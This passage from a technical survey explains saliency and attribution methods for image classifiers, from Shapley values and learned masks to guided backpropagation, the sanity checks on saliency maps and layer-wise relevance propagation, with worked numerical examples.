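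Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only linear explanation with three properties. The values must add up to the score, a feature that is absent from the original input must get zero, and if the model changes so that a segment contributes at least as much in every combination, that segment's value must not fall. The proof takes the scores of the partly hidden images as given, but those scores, and therefore the Shapley values, depend on the fill colour.

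They also told 52 people a story in which three men score 5, 4 and 0 and earn money according to the highest score, then asked how the men should divide it. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. This is evidence that people find Shapley values a fair way to divide prize money, but their judgement may not carry over to a network's score for a half-grey photograph, which is a less familiar quantity.

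Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of segments. That takes 8 passes for three segments, 65,536 for 16 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets, and its estimates are noisy for the same reason RISE's maps are. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for one comparison on handwritten digits, with single pixels as features.

### Learned masks

Instead of averaging over random masks, the user can search for one good mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a blurred version. They minimise

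λ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + f(Φ(x; m))

where Φ(x; m) is the masked image and f the probability of the class. The first term grows with the area removed, and λ sets how much that area counts against the drop in probability. The optimiser improves the mask by gradient descent over 300 steps. At two passes per step, one mask takes about 600, well below RISE's 4,000 to 8,000.

Learning a mask requires gradients from a backward pass through the network, so it needs white-box access, although Fong and Vedaldi describe the method as working for any black box. Occlusion also modifies the input but doesn't need this access, so a method's family doesn't determine what access it needs.

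Optimisation can also produce masks that lower the score by exploiting quirks of the network. In one early result, the mask contained swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learn the mask on a 28 by 28 grid, enlarge and blur it, penalise differences between neighbouring values, and shift the mask randomly by a few pixels at each step. As a check, they simplified the masks for 5,000 images and applied them with a constant colour, noise and blur in turn. The scores fell quickly with all three, which is good evidence that the masks mark regions the network uses and not only places where it is vulnerable to blur.

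Some masks were surprising. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Hiding each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

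The masks are less useful for finding objects. On about 20,000 photographs, the strongest point of the mask fell on the right object 37.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for occlusion. Fong and Vedaldi expected a modest result because the smallest damaging region may cover only part of an object or lie outside it. The smoothing also reduces accuracy when the object is very small.

On the car with two wheels, this mask would have to cover both. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite search, for the smallest region that preserves the score, which would need only one wheel. When both wheels are visible, fading one slightly doesn't change the car's score, so the gradient is zero. Fong and Vedaldi therefore start from a central disc just large enough to suppress 99% of the score. A later variant, extremal perturbations, addresses the choice of λ. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,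 it fixes the mask's area in advance and finds the most damaging mask of that size.

### Getting by with fewer passes

Recent work aims to reduce the number of passes while still using only the model's output scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) replaces RISE's average with Sobol indices, which measure how much each region contributes to variation in the score, alone and in combination with other regions. It reports better results than RISE with 4,000 passes, half as many as RISE used. With 492 passes, it reports a deletion score of 0.151, which it describes as competitive.

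Another approach, greedy search, reverses Zhou and colleagues' removal of segments by starting with everything hidden and repeatedly revealing the region that raises the score most. The number of passes grows with the square of the number of regions. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds the ranking from both ends, collecting unimportant regions as well as important ones, and reports a search 1.6 times as fast as plain greedy search. *PhaseWin* (2026) discards weak candidates early and compares only a few regions at a time, so the number of passes grows almost in proportion to the number of regions.

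This shortcut can give a worse ranking. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) improve the ranking by choosing a better starting set. Their CoPAIR method merges regions into coarse groups and tests the groups singly and in pairs. Their TRACE method finds a compact mask without gradients. It draws random masks with a fixed number of visible regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and draws the next masks mostly from the regions visible in those. The table gives their results on images from their "Correct" set, using about 64 regions. CLIP RN101 is a convolutional network trained to match images with captions.

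| Search | CLIP RN101 insertion | Passes | ResNet-101 insertion | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.668 | 4,080 | 0.841 | 4,080 |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 1,790 | 0.804 | 1,750 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 0.669 | 1,670 | 0.815 | 1,490 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.638 | 1,760 | 0.821 | 1,520 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 3,580 | 0.848 | 3,730 |

On CLIP, starting PhaseWin from CoPAIR's set matched greedy search with about 41% of the passes. On ResNet-101, it saved a similar share of passes but lost some of the insertion score. All these searches pick regions by how much they raise the score of a partly revealed image, which is nearly what insertion measures. This partly explains their high insertion scores, so comparing the searches with each other is more informative than comparing them with RISE or Grad-CAM.

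For Shapley values, the gains come from using each pass better. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) relies on the fact that a Shapley value depends only on differences between the score with a set of segments visible and the score with only the other segments visible. Anything the two scores have in common cancels, so the estimator needs to model only what remains. *ShapleyOG* (2026) combines the same property with a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested subsets. In its comparison of estimators for a ResNet-18 and 14 segments, the errors at 4,096 passes range from 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ to over 10⁻³. The reduction in passes is modest, however, because 14 segments have only 16,384 subsets, so four times as many passes would give the exact answer.

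Amortised estimation avoids repeated passes by training a second model to predict the explanation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It computes reliable Shapley estimates for a training set and trains a language model to predict them from the text. Each new explanation then takes one run of the language model and no queries to the classifier. Applying the same method to images, with 10,000 training images and 1,000 passes per explanation, would first take 10 million passes. The user would also have to trust the second model on images unlike those it was trained on.

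A single number per segment cannot show whether two segments can substitute for each other or are both needed. Interaction methods also score combinations of segments. With a and b again standing for the two wheels, the car score is a + b − ab if either wheel is enough, and the coefficient of −1 on ab shows that the wheels are interchangeable. If both wheels are needed, the score is ab, with a coefficient of +1. The number of possible combinations doubles with every added segment, but if only a few matter, they can be found with far fewer passes than there are combinations. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that an earlier general framework for interactions stopped scaling at about 20 features, while *SPEX* (2025), which searches for a small number of important combinations, handles about 1,000. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits decision trees to the recorded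 scores and extracts the interactions from the trees. *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* were designed for language models, where the features are words or passages, but 1,000 features would also be enough for a 31 by 31 grid of image patches.

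## Sending a signal back through the network: deconvnet, gradient and guided backpropagation

Occlusion and RISE find the evidence in an image by running the network hundreds or thousands of times. Sending a signal back from a chosen unit gives a value for every pixel in about two passes, but it requires white-box access. The deconvnet, the gradient map and guided backpropagation, all proposed in 2013 and 2014, work this way. They differ only in how they treat the ReLU, yet guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines where the gradient produces scattered dots. In later tests, the crisper pictures often revealed less about the network's decision.

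### The deconvnet, layer by layer

Zeiler and Fergus first run the network on a photograph and store the position of each pooling maximum, which they call a switch. Then they pick one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and work down to the pixels by reversing each layer in three steps:

1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that its switch recorded and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
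2. Rectification sets negative values to zero. A feature map is never negative after a ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus want the reconstructed maps to follow the same rule.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This is the transposed convolution described earlier.

For example, a filter that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour to the right turns the row of pixels (5, 2, 2, 6, 1) into (3, 0, −4, 5). The ReLU changes this to (3, 0, 0, 5), and pooling in pairs leaves (3, 5), with switches at positions 1 and 4. The deconvnet examines the second pooled unit by starting from (0, 5), which it unpools to (0, 0, 0, 5). Rectification changes nothing here, and the flipped filter spreads the 5 over two pixels, giving (0, 0, 0, 5, −5). This result marks the drop in brightness from 6 to 1 between the fourth and fifth pixels of the input. Without the switch, the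 5 could have come from either position 3 or position 4.

Because the switches come from one photograph, the projection resembles a small piece of that photograph. Zeiler and Fergus therefore projected the nine strongest activations of each channel to show which variations of a pattern activate the channel. Finding these activations among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes one forward pass per image, and the same passes can be used for every channel.

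The projections became more complex with depth. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to edges between colours, those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and those in layer 4 to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. In layer 5, some responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses. Nine photographs that activated one layer 5 channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

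### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a simpler case. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = wᵀI + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular photograph I₀ the first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by a linear function:

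S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + wᵀ(I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass computes w. Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three entries in w, so the map takes the largest of them, ignoring signs:

M(i, j) = max_c |w(i, j, c)|

Because the map drops the sign, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise the score or lower it.

Training uses the same calculation, but as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) note in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, it stops before the input because training does not change the pixels. Computing the gradient map takes the calculation one layer further, to the input.

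In a network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, the linear approximation is exact until a ReLU switches on or off or a pooling window gets a new maximum, so it can fail for larger changes to the input. Suppose two pixels x₁ and x₂ give the score 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, the score is 6 and the gradient is (3, 0), so the map shows x₂ as irrelevant. But raising x₂ to 6 lowers the score to 4. The map is blank for the same reason in the earlier car example, where only one of the two visible wheels is needed.

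### Guided backpropagation and the three ReLU rules

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an ImageNet classifier that shrinks the grid using convolutions with a step of 2 instead of pooling layers, so it has no switches. A deconvnet without switches still gave clear patterns for the first three layers, but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that units in higher layers respond to so many variations of a pattern that no single picture can represent them, so the method has to use information from a particular photograph.

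Their solution, guided backpropagation, takes this information from the ReLUs. It lets a value pass back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass and the arriving signal is positive too. The gradient checks only the forward input, and the deconvnet checks only the arriving signal. On four ReLUs, the rules give:

| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
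| Forward input | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Arriving signal | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient passes | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the other steps are the same for the gradient and the deconvnet. Both go back through a convolution by convolving with the flipped filter. At a max pooling layer, both send the signal only to the position that held the maximum, which the deconvnet records in a switch.

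ReLU 2 was off in the forward pass, so it contributed nothing to the chosen unit, but the deconvnet still passes its signal of 3. ReLU 1 was on, and raising its output would lower the chosen unit's activation. The gradient keeps this negative influence, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation drop it. Springenberg and colleagues drop it deliberately, so that the picture shows only what raises the unit's activation.

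The result is then no longer a derivative, and it can be wrong about which pixels matter. Suppose a positive pixel feeds two identical ReLUs, and the score is the output of one minus the output of the other. The score is zero whatever the pixel's value. The backward signals are 1 and −1, so the gradient is their sum, 0. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard the −1 and give the pixel a value of 1.

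Springenberg and colleagues compared the methods with and without switches by replacing the steps of 2 in their trained network with 2 by 2 max pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training could have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they also tried a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. They judged these results by eye, on a handful of photographs. Grün and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the methods they applied to photographs of an indigo bunting and a saxophone.

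### Redesigning a network and locating objects

Zeiler and Fergus used visualisation to improve AlexNet, which had set a record in the 2012 ImageNet challenge. They found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing, a false pattern that appears when a layer samples an image too coarsely. They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2.

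| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Revised network with more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Top-5 error is how often the correct class is missing from the network's first five guesses. The 2.1-point improvement in top-1 error may have come partly from changes outside the first layer. The revised network also used a step of 2 in its second layer and connected all the channels in layers 3 to 5, which AlexNet had divided between two graphics cards, and the published errors don't separate the effects of these changes. The deconvnet was needed only to diagnose the aliasing in the second layer. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can plot their weights as small images.

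Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a program must draw a box around the object. They expected a map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as a starting point for GraphCut, which separates an object from its background by colour. They took the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest map values and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest. They then drew the box around the largest connected region that GraphCut assigned to the object.

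The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, a supervised method. This is a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, without bounding boxes. Simonyan and colleagues had entered a fully supervised method the year before, which had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

Some of this success comes from the colour segmentation. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) outlined objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs by passing different maps to GrabCut, a similar method. As a baseline, they used the same blurred blob for every photograph. The table gives the average overlap with outlines drawn by people, as a percentage of the area that the two outlines cover together. DeSaliNet uses the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation.

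| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| DeSaliNet | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Deconvnet | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Fixed blob, no network | 46.3 | 46.3 |

The gradient improved on the blob by about 10 points, while the deconvnet improved on it by only 2. DeSaliNet's much sharper pictures gave no advantage over the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that GrabCut works better with a diffuse map than with one concentrated on outlines, which can leave holes in the object.

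### How much the chosen unit matters

A backward picture depends on the unit where the signal starts and on the information saved from the forward pass (the switches and a record of which ReLUs were on). To separate the two effects, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house and kept the saved information fixed. They sent signals back from the most active unit in a layer, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units.

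The pictures from the deconvnet, the gradient and DeSaliNet hardly changed, especially when the signal started at the class scores. A picture that appears to show the pattern a unit detects may therefore mostly show the photograph that excited the unit. We still learn something about the unit by finding that photograph, but the backward pass adds less than it seems to.

The saved information is enough to explain the resemblance. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to rebuild a photograph from a classifier's output together with the switches, the record of active ReLUs, or both. The error was 36% lower with the switches than with the ReLU record, and using both reduced it by another 15%. They compare this to the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. If the strengths of the waves are scrambled but their positions are kept, the outlines remain visible. Similarly,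 the switches and the ReLU record preserve where filters responded but not how strongly.

They also tried eight combinations of pooling and ReLU rules on a photograph of a trilobite. Dropping negative signals on the way back restored the outlines. Using the ReLU record made them sharper, and the switches added only a little. This fits the finding of Springenberg and colleagues that guided backpropagation works without switches.

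Gradient and DeSaliNet maps picked out the main object in a photograph, which is why they worked for segmentation. But Mahendran and Vedaldi found that choosing a different class score did not make the map highlight a different object. The maps are therefore poor evidence of why the network preferred one class to another.

### Replacing the learned weights

If a picture explains what a network has learned, the picture should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests.

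The weight-randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the class scores and moving down until every layer is random. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. At each stage, the test recomputes the map and compares it with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random.

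In the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of digits or clothes with shuffled labels. Each network memorised more than 95% of its training labels but did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit, so a person could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation.

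This shows why judging maps by eye is risky. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if the network didn't use the outline.

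Convolution alone can produce such outlines. In a one-layer convolutional network that sums its ReLU outputs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are on. If the filter subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it and the input row is (5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2), only the ReLU at the drop is on. The gradient is then (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0), which marks only the edge, even though the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

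Passing the tests is a minimal requirement. In a linear model, the gradient is just the list of weights, so randomizing the weights changes the map, as the test requires. This shows that the map depends on the model, but not that it identifies the pixels behind a decision. Failing is more informative, because a map that doesn't change with the weights can't help anyone find a fault in them. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* repeats this verdict on guided backpropagation but notes that the method does well on other measures.

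### Why the picture resembles the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input in a simple network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

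Let y be one patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects this filter's output at the patch to the chosen class score. For this patch, guided backpropagation computes

Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor max(vᵢ, 0) comes from dropping negative signals, and the condition keeps only the filters that responded to the patch. Because vᵢ and wᵢ are independent, the sum divided by N approaches the product of two averages as N grows.

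When vᵢ has a standard deviation of 1, the average of max(vᵢ, 0) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The filters that responded to the patch all point to its side of the space, and their components in other directions cancel out. With the other filters counted as zero, the average therefore points along y and has a length of about 0.40. The signal sent back to each patch is a rescaled copy of that patch, and the overlapping copies add up to the photograph. The class makes no difference, because the averages are the same for every class score.

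| Method | Average of the weight factor | Average filter along the patch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Deconvnet without pooling | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient and the deconvnet both leave only random noise. In the gradient, negative weights cancel the positive ones, and in the deconvnet, filters that didn't respond cancel those that did. With max pooling, the deconvnet also begins to recover the image, because the largest value in a window usually belongs to a filter that responded, so the switches exclude most of the filters that didn't.

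The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network treats the whole image as one patch, so it needs far more units. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

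Other experiments with random weights matched the theory. With 256 filters and no pooling, only guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat. Adding pooling made the deconvnet's image recognisable too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient produced noise.

The proof does not cover trained networks, whose weights are not independent random numbers. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters block some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. They also argue that the choice of class should hardly matter, because the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had almost identical distributions. This argument is weak because two units can have the same set of weights attached to different inputs and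 respond to quite different things.

Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are stronger evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew maps for two random classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the other two stayed almost the same.

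The result for the gradient seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change when they chose a different unit. The results may differ because they were measured differently. Two noisy maps can look alike because they mark the same region, but the distance between them is large if their values differ at almost every pixel. If that is the reason, the gradient does depend on the class, but a person may not be able to see how from the map.

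Nie and colleagues also found that training affects guided backpropagation more than the weight-randomisation test suggests. In the trained VGG-16, much of the background disappeared from the picture. When they kept the trained weights in the convolutional layers and randomised the later layers, the picture was almost the same as with full training. Guided backpropagation therefore shows which patches the convolutional filters let through, but hardly anything about how the later layers use them to choose a class.

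### An objection to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the weight-randomisation test because of the images used. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network should mark it. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit because the rest of the picture is blank. The two maps will then look alike even if the method represents both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often show one object in the centre.

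In statistical terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose measuring the effect of training on the map of an image x as

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where S is the map, Mₜ a network trained on task t, and M′ a random network. The probability is that of task t given the image. The original test corresponds to including only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

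They then built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they paired small ImageNet pictures from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label always came from the first group, so the network had to ignore the baboon. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from the network before fine-tuning marked both pictures.

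In another experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the object relevant to each network's task.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. They are less reassuring about ordinary classifiers, for which the original test found almost no change. The formula leaves open which tasks to include, and one specially built task is enough to make the effect nonzero. The evidence also consists of example maps that readers have to judge by eye. Because both methods pass once the tasks are chosen well, Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to rank methods, not that guided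 backpropagation is reliable. They suggest comparing methods separately for each task.

Yona and Greenfeld's results are also compatible with partial image recovery. Fine-tuning can make the convolutional filters block baboons, and guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out whichever class the user selected. Showing that the method explains a choice between classes would require one network that recognises both the espresso and the baboon, and a map that moves from one to the other when the selected class changes. Their experiments didn't test this because each network had only one relevant object to recognise.

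## Dividing the output score among the pixels

A gradient map shows how a class score would respond to small changes in the pixels, but not how much of the score each pixel accounts for. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that divides the score itself. Each unit gets a share of the score, called its relevance, and passes it down to the layer below until every pixel has a share. Class activation mapping divides the score among much larger regions, and Grad-CAM extends this to more kinds of network. All three methods need white-box access and at most about two passes through the network.

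### Conservation and the propagation rules

Bach and colleagues require the relevance in every layer to add up to the class score:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

where j runs over the units of one layer, i over those of the layer below, and p over the pixels. They call this requirement conservation, and they point out that it isn't enough to produce a sensible map. For a linear classifier, one could divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The shares would add up correctly, but all of them would have the same sign, so no pixel could count as evidence against the class.

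The result therefore depends on how each unit divides its relevance. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, where xᵢ is the input's activation and wᵢⱼ the weight. The sum of these contributions and the unit's bias (the constant it adds) is zⱼ, the value that goes into the ReLU. The main rules are:

- The basic rule gives input i the share (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.
- The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a constant ε, so the share is zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ when zⱼ is positive.
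- The positive-only rule drops negative contributions and divides Rⱼ among the positive ones in proportion to their size.

Bach and colleagues also generalize the positive-only rule by weighting positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α + β = 1. The positive-only rule is the case α = 1 and β = 0.

For example, a unit without a bias might have inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1) and relevance 1. Its contributions are then 3 and −2, which sum to 1. The table also gives the results of hiding each input in turn and of the Shapley value, with hidden inputs set to zero.

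| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The positive-only rule gives the second input nothing, although removing that input would raise the unit's output from 1 to 3. The basic rule keeps the negative share, but it turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 3 and −2. These shares grow in magnitude as the contributions come closer to cancelling. If the second weight were −1.45, the contributions would be 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1, and the same relevance of 1 would become 30 and −29. The epsilon rule limits this growth by absorbing some of the relevance, and in the table it absorbs half. Grün and colleagues used a much smaller ε of 0.001 for VGG-16.

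Negative shares can be informative. Bach and colleagues also applied their method to an older type of classifier that counts local patterns instead of using a neural network. In the maps for "aeroplane", the tail consistently got negative relevance, while blue sky seemed to count in favour of the class.

### Gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same map as multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the class score with respect to activation xⱼ, and suppose that Rⱼ = xⱼgⱼ. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score and the gradient is 1. If the unit's ReLU is on, xⱼ equals zⱼ, so Rⱼ / zⱼ is simply gⱼ. The relevance of input i is then

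Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ = xᵢgᵢ

because the chain rule gives gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. A unit whose ReLU is off has no relevance and passes back no gradient. The same step works for every layer down to the pixels. In the example, the gradient is (3, −1) and the input (1, 2), so their product is (3, −2), as in the table.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that, apart from the effect of ε, the epsilon rule is equivalent to an ordinary backward pass in which f(z)/z replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity f, followed by multiplication by the input. For ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are equal. For a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at z = 0, the ratio becomes very large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting maps concentrated on a few features.

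Dividing by a small zⱼ is less of a problem in a ReLU network than it looks, because the relevance shrinks along with zⱼ. If the unit with contributions of 3 and −2.9 were the output, its relevance would be 0.1 and the shares would be 3 and −2.9 instead of 30 and −29. Their magnitudes would still be about thirty times the output score.

Biases break conservation but not the equality with gradient times input. If the example unit had a bias of 1, its output and relevance would be 2. The inputs would still get 3 and −2, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. In the earlier car example, the gradient is zero when both wheels are visible, so the whole score goes to the bias.

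Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the map measures. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for future capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10) and shows where an extra dollar would earn more. With 1,000 dollars in the first investment and 10 in the second, gradient times input gives (1,050, 100), which shows how much of the capital came from each investment.

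### Positive-only maps and the chosen class

The positive-only rule avoids inflated values and produces clean maps, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that these maps hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain. They computed a map for each of VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture of both animals. With both maps scaled between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

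The cause is repeated mixing. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in that lower layer. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance in the left unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it in the right unit.

| Layers passed | "Cat": left, right | "Dog": left, right |
|---|---|---|
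| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 30%, 70% |
| 2 | 58%, 42% | 42%, 58% |
| 5 | 50.5%, 49.5% | 49.5%, 50.5% |

After five layers, the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns any starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each unit instead passed 3 times its relevance straight down and −2 times to the other side, the gap between the explanations would grow fivefold at every layer.

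To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. On 200 images, most of the rules tested reached at least 0.99, including the popular choice of α = 2 and β = −1. Even in a network of six layers, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. The basic rule did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. DeepLIFT did converge when they removed the mixing, which is strong evidence that the loss of negative relevance causes the convergence.

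Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised, so some of the insensitivity in that test was an error. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't change when they randomised VGG-16's last layer.

Two methods use subtraction to make the maps more specific to the chosen class. Contrastive relevance propagation makes one map for that class and another for all the other classes, scales each to the same total and keeps the positive part of the difference. Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts in the final layer, where it also uses the negated weights. Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the maps more class-specific, but argue that more fully connected layers would remove the improvement. They object that contrastive relevance propagation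 magnifies a tiny difference between two nearly identical maps. However, a tiny difference can still carry information about the class, unless it is so small that rounding errors obscure it.

Another reply is to use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule, with ε = 1, in the fully connected layer and the α–β rule in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues tested a similar combination on VGG-16, the maps did change after they randomised the weights. But the upper layers could only make whole regions brighter or darker, and the fine structure within each region stayed the same. In ResNet-50, whose last convolutions mix a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, the convergence remained global. So even where the combination works, the crisp outlines in a map do not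 explain the choice of class, though the location of the highlighted regions may.

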